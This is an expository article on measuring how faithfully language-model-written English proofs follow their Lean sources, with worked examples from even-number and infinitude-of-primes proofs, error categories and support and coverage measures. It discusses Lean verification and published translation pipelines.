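# Measuring whether natural-language proofs written by language models follow their formal sources

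## Lean proofs and their written versions

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is one such language, and the proof assistant, the program that checks the proofs, is also called Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians and gives its library, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. Mathlib is a collection of mathematics that people have already formalized. Miller (2025), in *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*, counted 103,000 definitions and 207,000 theorems in it. A new Lean proof can cite any of them, much as a paper cites earlier papers.

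Few people read Lean code to learn mathematics. Most want an ordinary mathematical text, which language models can now write from the code. We call this text the written proof, and the formal proof it is meant to convey the source proof. Lean has checked the source proof but not the written proof, which may differ from its source even when it is fluent and persuasive. Logical fidelity is the degree to which the written proof keeps the claims, assumptions and dependencies of its source.

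Whether written proofs follow their formal sources is a practical question in late 2026 because important proofs now appear first as Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies a proof of 17 million lines and leaves the explanation of its ideas to mathematicians at large. Most readers will depend on prose to understand the proof, and language models already help write that prose. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), for example, is an unfinished 265-page guide produced with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini.

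### The sum of two even numbers

A very small theorem is enough to show what a formal proof looks like. Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, introduce Lean with the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. This is their proof with the variables renamed:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) :
    Even a ∧ Even b → Even (a + b) := by
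  intro ⟨⟨r, ha⟩, ⟨s, hb⟩⟩
  have key : a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) := by
    rw [Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm s, ← Nat.add_assoc, ← Nat.add_assoc]
    rw [ha, hb]
    rw [← Nat.add_assoc]
  exact ⟨r + s, key⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that, for any natural numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself, so "a is even" means that a = r + r for some r.

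Everything after the first `by` is the proof, and it consists of commands called tactics. A tactic changes the proof state, which is the list of hypotheses available and goals left at that point. Lean displays the proof state while the author works, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Here is how the state changes:

| After the tactic | What is newly available | What remains to be proved |
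|---|---|---|
| (start) | the numbers a and b | if a and b are even, then a + b is even |
| `intro` | r and s, with a = r + r and b = s + s | a + b is even |
| `have` | nothing yet | a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), with the main goal waiting |
| first `rw` | nothing | a + b = r + r + s + s |
| second `rw` | nothing | r + r + (s + s) = r + r + s + s |
| third `rw` | the equation a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), under the name `key` | a + b is even |
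| `exact` | nothing | no goals |

The `intro` tactic assumes that a and b are even and unpacks the definition, which yields the numbers r and s. The `have` tactic introduces an intermediate claim, which is proved before the proof returns to the main goal. Each `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces part of the goal with something equal to it. The first uses the library's associativity and commutativity laws for addition to rearrange the right-hand side. The second substitutes r + r for a and s + s for b, and the third moves one pair of brackets. Both sides are then identical, so Lean closes the intermediate goal. Finally, `exact` supplies the number r + s and the evidence that adding it to itself gives a + b, as the definition of "even" requires.

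A faithful written proof might read:

> Suppose that a and b are even. Then there are numbers r and s with a = r + r and b = s + s. Adding these and regrouping gives a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), so a + b is even.

The written proof replaces three rewrites with the word "regrouping". It keeps the rest of the argument: two separate numbers r and s, the equation that links them to a + b, and the choice of r + s as the number to double.

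### What the kernel certifies

Tactics are instructions that Lean runs to build a proof term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people type. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term obeys the core language's rules, according to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the official manual, the Lean Language Reference. A badly programmed tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, and at worst it causes "a confusing error message", according to the manual's *Tactic Proofs*.

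If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An author can, however, fill a gap with the command `sorry`, which uses an axiom in place of the missing proof. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people announcing results, therefore recommends printing the axioms a theorem depends on and checking that only Lean's three standard ones appear.

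Kernels can also have bugs, and Lean's has had one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For these it recommends the tool `comparator`, which checks the proved theorem against a trusted copy of the statement and can run several independently written kernels on the proof. These precautions make the certificate for the formal proof very strong, but it still covers only that proof.

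Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no nth powers of positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof. If the mistake had instead produced a true statement that was easier to prove than the intended one, Lean would have accepted a proof of it.

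Lean's check also doesn't cover the accompanying text, even when it is in the same file. The Lean Language Reference explains that Lean treats comments as whitespace. Someone could add a comment above the theorem on even numbers saying that the proof is by induction on a, and the file would compile exactly as before.

Lean is also designed to treat all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, a principle that logicians call proof irrelevance. The official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves a version of the even-numbers theorem twice, first with each inference spelled out and then in a compressed form, and Lean accepts either one. But the difference matters to someone who wants to know how the theorem was proved. Fidelity is a relation between a text and one particular proof, and the kernel does not check it.

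### Four properties of a written proof

When people call a written proof "correct", they may mean any of four properties. The proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its assumptions by the steps given. It proves the right theorem if that conclusion is the one readers were told it would prove. It follows the source proof if it has high logical fidelity. It is readable if its intended readers can understand it in a reasonable amount of time. The short written proof above has all four properties, and small changes to it remove them one at a time.

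Changing a single letter can make a proof invalid. Suppose the text had said that a = r + r and b = r + r, and so a + b = (r + r) + (r + r). This reads just as smoothly, but using r in both equations makes a and b equal, so the argument no longer covers a case like 4 + 6.

A text can also be valid but prove too little. "The number a + a is even, because it is a added to itself" correctly proves a weaker theorem. Similar mismatches occur between published papers and their Lean code. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who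 saw "Lean code" beside the title could easily assume it did.

Now a text that is valid, proves the right theorem and is easy to read, but does not follow the source:

> A whole number is even exactly when its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The last digit of a + b depends only on the last digits of a and b. Adding any two of those five digits gives a number that ends in one of them, so a + b is even.

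The written proof is valid, but it does not describe the Lean proof. It argues from last digits, while the Lean proof regroups terms in r and s. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the idea. Mathlib's definition of "even" applies to anything that can be added, and the regrouping argument, unlike the one from last digits, carries over directly to polynomials with whole-number coefficients.

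The opposite failure is a text that follows the source so closely that nobody would want to read it:

> Take r with a = r + r and s with b = s + s. We claim that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). By associativity, the right-hand side is r + (s + (r + s)). By commutativity, this is r + ((r + s) + s). Applying associativity in reverse twice gives (r + (r + s)) + s and then ((r + r) + s) + s. Substituting for a and b turns the left-hand side into (r + r) + (s + s), which is ((r + r) + s) + s by associativity in reverse. The two sides agree, so a + b is r + s added to itself, and is therefore even.

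In a literal translation of a Lean proof, every clause corresponds to something in the code, and most clauses spell out what a reader would have accepted unstated. Hattrori and colleagues observe that translating a formal proof piece by piece and joining the results often produces unnatural and incomprehensible text. The problem is severe for research-scale proofs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays that written versions of the claimed proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

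The four properties partly depend on one another. A text that keeps every claim, assumption and dependency of a checked proof is also valid, because the kernel has already accepted the argument. But a valid text can be unfaithful, as the last-digit proof shows, so a grader who confirms that the mathematics is good still has to check it against the source. Readability works against faithfulness, because a readable text has to leave things out and somebody must decide which things matter. Even the example here has a doubtful case. The textbook version defines an even number as 2 times something, while the proof above uses r + r. Most mathematicians would not notice if a written proof swapped one for the other, but a strict comparison with the source would count it as a change.

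### Two directions of translation

Informalization is translation from a formal language into natural language. Formalization is the reverse, and is called autoformalization when a machine does it. Much more research exists on autoformalization, but there are several reasons to be careful about applying its results to informalization.

In formalization, a system can compile each Lean proof it writes, discard the failures and try again. Informalization has no equivalent check on its output, because the kernel can verify the Lean input but not the English prose. A high success rate at producing Lean that compiles therefore partly reflects how well a model uses the kernel's feedback, which it doesn't have when it writes English.

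A Lean proof that compiles can also mislead people about the text it was translated from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The text factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a proof that compiled. The Lean proof was sound, but the original text was still wrong. In informalization, the error would be in the output instead of the input. A sound Lean proof may be turned into a faulty text, which readers may trust because its source is sound.

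Formalization and informalization also require different skills. Miller notes that papers are too informal to go straight into Lean, and that people have to transform and expand them first. A model that formalizes must supply missing detail and resolve ambiguities, while one that informalizes starts from an unambiguous text with far too much detail and must choose what to drop. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is harder than any computable problem, but their result therefore concerns formalization and does not show that informalization is equally hard.

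A published paper with a matching Lean file isn't a ready-made answer key either. Miller points out that the structure of the Lean code may have no obvious connection to that of the paper. A model could therefore describe the code accurately and still disagree with the paper at many points.

Miller and the mathematician Patrick Massot set a more modest standard for the rule-based translator they built, that its output should at least be "not wrong". The standard is meant to exclude false statements, though ambiguities and omissions still count as bugs. Miller doubted that language models could meet it, because more training makes wrong output less likely but doesn't rule it out. Models have improved a great deal since that talk in 2025, but there is still no guarantee that their output is free of false statements, which is why fidelity has to be measured.

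Many studies in both directions deal only with theorem statements. Hattrori and colleagues distinguish their work, which translates whole proofs, from an earlier project that used GPT-4 to translate only formal propositions. The last-digit text would get full marks on a test of statements alone, since it states the theorem accurately and departs from its source only in the proof.

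## What counts as an added step, an omission or a contradiction

A written proof can differ from its source in many places without being wrong, so anyone who measures logical fidelity has to decide which differences count as errors. Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes makes a good test case because it is short and because Hattrori and colleagues published a machine-written version of it. The theorem states that, for every natural number n, there is a prime p that is at least as large as n. This is the proof in Mathlib, with some names changed and comments added to match the steps listed below it:

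```lean
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p :=                  -- the statement
  let p := minFac (n ! + 1)                      -- step 1
  have ne_one : n ! + 1 ≠ 1 :=                   -- step 2
    ne_of_gt <| succ_lt_succ <| factorial_pos _
  have prime_p : Prime p := minFac_prime ne_one  -- step 3
  have large : n ≤ p :=                          -- step 8, using steps 4 to 7
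    le_of_not_ge fun h =>                        -- step 4
      have div_fact : p ∣ n ! :=                 -- step 5
        dvd_factorial (minFac_pos _) h
      have div_one : p ∣ 1 :=                    -- step 6
        (Nat.dvd_add_iff_right div_fact).2 (minFac_dvd _)
      prime_p.not_dvd_one div_one                -- step 7
  ⟨p, large, prime_p⟩
```

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and `p ∣ n !` means that p divides n!. In English, the proof takes eight steps:

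1. Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1.
2. Since n! is positive, n! + 1 is not 1, which has no such factor.
3. It follows that p is prime.
4. Suppose that p ≤ n.
5. Then p is one of the numbers from 1 to n, so it divides their product, n!.
6. Since p also divides n! + 1, it divides 1.
7. No prime divides 1, so the supposition in step 4 is false.
8. Therefore n ≤ p.

### Five kinds of error

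An unsupported step is a claim or inference in the written proof that has no basis in the source. For example, a model might add Bertrand's postulate, that for every n ≥ 1 there is a prime greater than n and at most 2n. The theorem is true, but nothing in the Lean proof corresponds to it.

An omission is a step of the source that the written proof leaves out. Hattrori and colleagues give an example from a generated proof that the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the positive real numbers is 0. The text shows that the infimum is at most 0 and then combines this with "the prior conclusion" that it is at least 0, but that conclusion does not appear earlier in the text. The gap is small because the text has already shown that 0 is a lower bound.

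An altered claim or assumption has a counterpart in the source but differs from it in content. A text that took p to be the largest prime factor of n! + 1 would alter step 1, although the argument would still work, because any prime factor will do. Other alterations make a statement trivial or false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), which deals with translating theorem statements into Lean, gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. This means that there is one point x where the function is at least as large as it is at every point y. Swapping the quantifiers lets x depend on y, which makes the statement trivial because x can be y. Dropping the assumption that the set is nonempty makes the theorem false, since an empty set has no points. Lean accepts both faulty versions as well-formed statements.

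An alteration can also make a claim stronger. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. When a step was vague or trivial, the system sometimes produced a stronger claim than the student meant.

In a changed dependency, the text keeps a claim but gives a different reason for it. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, found one while translating Euclid's *Elements* into Lean. Their English edition cites Proposition I-9, on cutting an angle in half, where Euclid cuts a line in half and the correct reference is I-10.

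Changed dependencies can also make an argument circular. In the Lean proof, p is prime because n! + 1 is not 1. A text could reverse this and argue that n! + 1 is not 1 because it has the prime factor p. Every claim would match the source, but the proof would assume what it needed to show. Changing only the order of the steps does not make an argument circular. Hattrori and colleagues' generated text establishes that n! + 1 is not 1 before it introduces p, while the Lean code introduces p first. Neither step uses the other, so the dependencies are the same. Mao and colleagues are stricter and require the steps of a Lean proof to come in the same order as Euclid's sentences.

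A logical breakdown is a place where the written proof contradicts itself or its conclusion does not follow from its earlier steps. The circular argument is one example. This is the only one of these errors that graders can find without looking at the source. Because the kernel has already accepted the source, a breakdown means that the model dropped, added or changed something.

Hattrori and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method on 17 proofs and found that four of the texts contained reasoning absent from the original, substantial inconsistencies, or both. Readers can't tell from this combined figure how many of the four had substantial inconsistencies and how many only added reasoning.

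### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

Researchers who study automatic summaries make similar distinctions. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use the term hallucination for any part of a summary that the document does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, while an extrinsic one adds information from outside it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article reporting that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. In a summary of that article, the claim that regulators rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, and the claim that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic because the article doesn't mention any such trials.

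Altered claims correspond to intrinsic hallucinations, and unsupported steps correspond to extrinsic ones. The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction doesn't cover omissions, because they add no content. It also doesn't cover breakdowns in the proof that graders can find from the text alone.

Extrinsic content can be true, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic content in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles was wrong, but that figure is for models from 2020. Even so, one of those models correctly added an election year that the article had left out.

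Researchers disagree about whether such a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept one if it improves the summary. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a stricter view of translation, where any content without a basis in the input is undesirable. A written proof compresses its source, as a summary does, and has to preserve the logic, as a translation does. The stricter view makes more sense for measuring fidelity. A remark about Bertrand's postulate may interest readers, but they may also think that Lean has checked it. The writer can prevent this by marking the remark as an addition.

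The summarization rule from Maynez and colleagues is too generous for mathematics because it does not count a claim as added if a reader could infer it from the document. A sufficiently patient reader could infer every theorem that follows from the same axioms, by any valid route. The last-digit proof about even numbers would pass this test, although it is unrelated to its Lean source. Under a narrower rule, the source supports a written claim if the claim restates something available at the corresponding point in the source, or follows from it by a step that the intended reader would find routine.

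### Which form of the Lean proof is the source

Graders also have to choose which form of the Lean proof to compare the text with: the tactic script that a person or model wrote, the proof states between tactics, or the proof term that the kernel checks.

The choice matters most when a single tactic does a lot of work. The tactic `linarith` proves facts about linear inequalities, and Mathlib's documentation includes an example with three hypotheses about rational numbers x, y and z:

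- `h1`: 2x < 3y
- `h2`: −4x + 2z < 0
- `h3`: 12y − 4z < 0

The three inequalities cannot all be true, and the script proves it with the single word `linarith`. When Lean runs `linarith`, the tactic moves everything to the left-hand sides and searches for multipliers that make them cancel. Here the multipliers 4, 2 and 1 work:

> 4(2x − 3y) + 2(−4x + 2z) + (12y − 4z) = 0

Each bracket is negative by hypothesis, so the sum is negative too. That gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The tactic then turns this argument into a proof term.

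Now suppose that a written proof explains the same line with a chain of inequalities: z < 2x by `h2`, 2x < 3y by `h1` and 3y < z by `h3`, so z < z. Whether the writer has added anything depends on the form of the source:

| Form of the source | What it contains for this line | Does it contain the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic script | the word `linarith` | no |
| Proof states | three inequalities before the tactic, no goals after it | no |
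| Proof term | the multipliers and the cancellation | yes, in another form |

The chain matches the proof term because it is the equation above divided by 4. A grader who works from the proof states could also accept it, since each inequality follows from a hypothesis by one routine step.

The verdict is less clear when the hypotheses allow more than one argument. Suppose they are a < b, b < a, b < c and c < a. A contradiction follows from a < b and b < a, but also from the longer chain a < b < c < a. Only the proof term shows which argument `linarith` used. If the text gives the other argument, it has a changed dependency relative to the term but not relative to the script. The tactic also has two search methods, so switching between them could change the term while the rest of the script stayed the same.

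In an earlier Lean version of the *Elements*, a similar tactic, `euclid_finish`, replaced many of Euclid's sentences. Mao and colleagues object that it may not reach the conclusion by Euclid's steps. Informalization has the reverse problem, because the model has to describe steps that the script does not show. Hattori and colleagues gave their model each tactic with the proof states before and after it, so any account of what happened in between would be the model's own reconstruction.

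The proof term can settle disputes about automated tactics, but it is a poor standard for a whole text. It spells out every rewrite, so almost any readable proof would seem full of omissions. It also loses the author's division of the proof into tactics. According to *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, a lecture file from Brown's CS1715, Lean's environment "stores no trace of a tactic". A sensible compromise is to compare the text with the proof states and consult the term only where the text explains what an automated tactic did. Graders should report which standard they used, because it can change a text's score.

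### Steps that a text may leave out

Lean requires a justification for every step, even those no human reader would question. Imperial College London's course notes give the example of deducing a + a < d + b from a < b, b ≤ c and c = d. Most people would call this obvious, but proving it in Lean without automation means finding library lemmas such as `lt_of_lt_of_le` and `add_lt_add`. A written proof that cited those lemmas would be harder to read and no more convincing.

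Mathematicians leave out such steps on purpose. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits certain intentional gaps but does not remove them all. There is no exact limit on how large a gap may be, and Mao and colleagues call the decision "inherently subjective". They also argue that no translation from text to Lean can be completely faithful, because a formal proof has to fill the gaps in the text. An informalization could keep every step, but it would be as tedious as the literal version of the even-numbers proof.

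Automated tactics can roughly test whether a step is trivial. Mao and colleagues collected 311 assumptions on which Euclid's sentences rely, and had a program try to prove each one with up to six tactics, including `linarith`. The tactics failed on 33, which the program marked as gaps. Graders of written proofs could likewise treat an omitted step as trivial if a tactic can prove it from what the text has already established. The results would sometimes be wrong. `linarith` can combine more inequalities than a reader could follow at a glance. According to the Imperial notes, it also cannot handle absolute values directly, so it may fail on a step that any student would accept.

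An omission is harder to defend when the missing step is a separate case. Euclid's Proposition III-35 is about two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid proves it when both lines pass through the centre and when neither does, but not when only one does. Mao and colleagues added this case to their Lean version. If a model translated the Lean proof into English without the added case, the translation would resemble Euclid's proof but omit an essential step of the Lean one.

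Custom also affects what writers may leave out. The usual English statement of the theorem about maximums doesn't mention that the set must be nonempty. If a model drops this assumption when it translates from Lean, many textbooks would do the same, but a strict grader would still record an altered assumption.

### Two fractions

Once graders have chosen a form of the source, listed its essential steps and divided the text into claims, they can calculate two fractions:

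> support = supported claims in the written proof ÷ all claims in the written proof
>
> coverage = essential source steps that the written proof conveys ÷ all essential source steps

The fractions are a way to organize the problem, not an established standard for written proofs. They adapt two measures from summarization research. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to check each sentence of a summary for errors and match the summary against a list of key facts. It defines faithfulness as the share of sentences without errors, and completeness as the share of key facts that the summary includes. In its example, one of three sentences is correct and the summary includes three of four key facts, so faithfulness is 33% and completeness is 75%. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) still uses this measure of completeness and notes that it does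 not directly assess faithfulness.

The scores of a written proof can differ even more. Take the eight numbered steps of the primes proof as the essential ones, and consider this text:

> Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1. Then p is prime, and p is at least n.

The source supports all three claims, so support is 3/3, or 100%. But the text conveys only steps 1, 3 and 8, so it states the result without proving it, and coverage is 3/8, or about 38%.

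A longer text might make one claim for each of the eight steps and add eight claims about the distribution of primes that have no basis in the Lean proof. Its coverage would be 8/8, or 100%, but its support would be 8/16, or 50%. Even if the additions are true and make the text a good introduction to prime numbers, it would be a poor guide to what Lean has checked.

Both fractions depend on how graders count. If one of a text's four sentences is unsupported, the text scores 75% for support. If the graders split each of the other three sentences into three claims, the same text scores 90% (9/10). Mao and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing Euclid's proofs into segments with at most one assertion each and having experts check the division. Coverage also depends on which steps are listed as essential, and a grader who counted every detail in the proof term would list far more than eight.

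A proof can also have a high percentage of correct steps and still contain a fatal error. Unlike a news summary, which is still mostly right with one wrong sentence in 20, a proof with that error rate may prove nothing, because later steps can rely on the invalid one. Graders therefore need to report logical errors separately from the percentage.

The fractions also don't reflect changed dependencies unless graders count each "because" as a claim. Without that rule, the circular argument about n! + 1 could score 100% on both fractions. Published measures handle these problems differently. Hattrori and colleagues use five labels for individual steps and a key-point score that resembles coverage, while ProofScore, designed for translation into Lean, also accounts for the proof's structure.

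### A strict inequality in the primes proof

The text that Hattrori and colleagues generated from the primes proof follows the Lean version closely, except at step 4, where the assumption p ≤ n becomes p < n. The next sentence of the generated text begins "Since p ≤ n".

The model replaced the assumption p ≤ n with the stronger assumption p < n, which excludes the case p = n. This is an altered assumption rather than an unsupported step, because the supposition has a counterpart in the source. The two inequalities don't contradict each other, since p ≤ n follows from p < n.

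The conclusion still holds because the theorem requires only a prime p that is at least n. The text derives a contradiction from p < n, which leaves p ≥ n. The Lean proof derives a contradiction from p ≤ n, which leaves the stronger result p > n, but it then uses the lemma `le_of_not_ge` to conclude only that n ≤ p.

The lost information could be useful. Mathlib next proves that the primes have no upper bound, which requires a prime strictly greater than n. It gets one by applying this theorem to n + 1. A careful reader of the Lean proof could notice that the original p was already greater than n, which the generated text doesn't indicate.

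How serious the mismatch is depends partly on the form of the source. The script has only `fun h =>` where the proof assumes p ≤ n. Lean infers from `le_of_not_ge` that `h` is p ≤ n, and the proof state shows it. Someone who read only the script might well assume that `h` is p < n, the ordinary negation of n ≤ p. Hattrori and colleagues also replace p ≤ n with p < n in their own English summary of the Lean proof.

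A lenient grader would give the generated text 8/8 for coverage, and a strict one 7/8, or 88%. The text makes about 12 claims, not counting restatements of the theorem, so its support would be 100% or 92%. The strict grader would also have to decide whether to count two smaller differences, though few mathematicians would object to either. The lemma `dvd_factorial` requires p to be positive, which the text doesn't mention. To show that p divides 1, the text subtracts n! from n! + 1, while the Lean proof uses a lemma about sums.

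The same change from ≤ to < would be serious if the theorem stated that there is a prime strictly greater than n. The proof by contradiction would then have to assume p ≤ n. A text that assumed p < n would not rule out p = n, so its conclusion would not follow.

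## How models write a proof from Lean code

The change from ≤ to < in the primes proof happened between the Lean file and the final text. Where such errors arise depends on how a system produces its prose. A rule-based translator ties every sentence to a piece of the formal proof, while a language model writes more freely. Developers try to keep the model's text close to the source with templates, explanations, instructions or a second model that checks the result.

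### Translation by rules

Daniel Chester published a method for translating formal proofs into English in 1976. Many early systems worked from a low-level version of the proof, and their output was full of steps that no reader needed. Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable (1999), in *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs*, started from tactics instead. They took their wording conventions from a collection of texts, and their system queried the theorem prover for information that readers need but the formal reasoning does not explicitly use.

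The translator that Miller and Massot built for Lean also starts from tactics. Each kind of tactic has a "describer", a small program that turns a use of the tactic into structured text. Tactics such as `exact` and `apply` can hide a lot of reasoning in their arguments. For these, the translator takes the proof term that the tactic generated, breaks it into simpler tactics and describes those, so it doesn't have to guess what the tactic did. The output is a web page on which readers can open a step to see more detail, so the text can be short without losing anything. The translator's range is narrow because people have to write the vocabulary for each area of mathematics by hand. In 2025 it mainly covered topology.

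*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a newer system intended to have a wider range. It converts Lean into Dedukti, a minimal formal language that serves as a hub for several proof assistants, and then applies a grammar that can produce English, French, German or Swedish. The worked example is a theorem statement, that if a and c are odd, then ab + bc is even for every integer b. Proofs are harder to make readable. Ranta concedes that the output of earlier rule-based systems becomes hard to read as statements and proofs grow more complex, and calls fluency "a genuine research problem".

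A bad rule produces the same mistake wherever it applies, but a developer can trace the mistake to the rule and correct it once. Miller prefers rules for this reason. A language model, by contrast, may get a step wrong in one proof and get the same step right in the next.

### One rewrite in a five-stage pipeline

Hattrori and colleagues combine rules with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini in their experiments. The first rewrite in the proof about even numbers shows how their method works:

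```lean
rw [Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm s, ← Nat.add_assoc, ← Nat.add_assoc]
```

In the first stage, before the system translates any proof, the model writes a plain-language explanation of every theorem and definition in Lean and Mathlib. It begins with the modules that depend on no others, so when it reaches a theorem, it can usually draw on its explanations of the definitions involved. For `Nat.add_assoc`, it would write that addition of natural numbers is associative. Lean does not check these explanations. A mistake in one can reach every proof that cites the theorem, and a mistake about a definition can also spread to later explanations.

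In the second stage, a program extracts the syntax tree of the proof, the tactic, its arguments, the library results it cites, and the proof states before and after it. This stage uses no language model, so none of the extracted information is invented.

The third stage turns the tactic into a sentence. The system chooses a template by rule. For `rw`, the choice depends on whether the tactic rewrites the goal, a hypothesis or both, and on whether it does so with library theorems, hypotheses or both. This rewrite applies library theorems to the goal, so the template is:

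> By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter].

The model fills the slots from the proof states and the library entries, with the help of a few worked examples. The result might be:

> By using the associative and commutative laws of addition, the goal a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) becomes a + b = r + r + s + s.

The second rewrite substitutes for a and b, so its template has a slot for assumptions instead of theorems. With the library in place, templates raised the share of correct step descriptions from 54% to 89%, but the model can still fill a slot incorrectly.

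The prompt bans the arrows that Lean uses to mark the conversion of a number from one type to another, which could cause errors. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 0 − 1 is 0, but for integers it is −1. If n is the natural number 0, subtracting 1 and then converting the result to an integer gives 0, while converting n first gives −1. Without the arrows, both expressions are written as "n − 1".

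The fourth stage arranges the sentences in a tree. The theorem is the root, the `have` step that claims a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) is a branch, and the three rewrites are its leaves. In the fifth stage, the model summarizes from the leaves up. It turns the three rewrites into a short proof of the intermediate claim, then combines that with the other steps into a proof of the theorem. The finished proof may describe a rewrite only as "regrouping". The model translates the theorem statement in a separate request.

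Hattrori and colleagues compare this repeated summarizing to a sieve that filters out trivial details. It works less well on simple proofs, which are summarized fewer times and so keep more of these details. Summarizing can also remove something essential, and it gives the model more freedom than filling slots does. To get natural prose, the researchers also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 1.0 for summaries and 0.4 for steps.

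Summaries can also present goals as facts, because many of the sentences describe goals. After the first rewrite, a + b = r + r + s + s still has to be proved, since the proof hasn't yet used a = r + r and b = s + s. Writing "by associativity and commutativity, a + b = r + r + s + s" would treat the equation as already proved and give the wrong reason for it.

The slip in the primes proof may have an earlier origin. Hattrori and colleagues translated a version that puts the whole argument by contradiction inside a single `have` tactic. The assumption p ≤ n exists only within that argument, so the proof states before and after the tactic don't include it, and the model had to infer it.

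### A false theorem and an invented reason

Hattrori and colleagues also published some longer outputs beside the Lean code, and comparing the two reveals more serious errors. One of the theorems is about balls in a vector space with a notion of length. The closed ball of radius r around x contains the points at distance at most r from x, and the open ball contains those at distance less than r. According to the Lean theorem, the interior of the closed ball is the open ball if r is not 0.

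The generated text states this result for any metric space (a set with a suitable notion of distance) and drops the condition on r. That theorem is false. In a space of two points at distance 1, the closed ball of radius 1 around either point is the whole space, and so is its interior, but the open ball of radius 1 contains only the centre.

The body of the text is closer to the source. It scales and adds vectors, which an arbitrary metric space does not allow, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. But the Lean proof treats the cases r < 0 and r > 0, while the text treats r < 0 and r ≥ 0. Its argument for r ≥ 0 needs a distance to be positive, which fails when r = 0. The wrong kind of space probably comes from missing context. The theorem as printed doesn't specify what the space `E` is, and the definition of a closed ball applies to metric spaces in general.

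The other error is in a proof of Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides. At one point the Lean proof needs 2ab ≥ 0, where a and b are two of those lengths. The tactic `positivity` proves this but, like `linarith`, doesn't show an argument, and the model made one up. It wrote that 2ab is nonnegative because it appears multiplied by the sine of an angle. This doesn't follow, because negative numbers can be multiplied by sines too. The text had already given a good reason, that a and b are positive because the points are distinct.

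### Herald's line-by-line translations

*Herald* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) translated much more of Mathlib, about 291,000 statements and 44,000 proofs. Gao and colleagues found that when a theorem depended on a definition that had no translation yet, the model often made one up and translated the theorem less well. They therefore sorted Mathlib into levels, so that each statement depends only on statements in lower levels, and translated from the bottom up. Hattrori and colleagues built their library on the same principle. Gao and colleagues also gave the model each theorem's full name, any comments by its human authors, neighbouring theorems and the assumptions about each variable. Those assumptions might have prevented the error about metric spaces.

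The model translates a proof one line at a time. For each line, it is given the proof states before and after, and a human-written explanation of the logic behind that kind of tactic. It then combines the translated lines into a whole proof. The explanations guide the model but, unlike a template, do not fix the form of its sentences. The dataset leaves out proofs written directly as terms, the style of Mathlib's primes proof, because Gao and colleagues consider them a poor guide to the reasoning.

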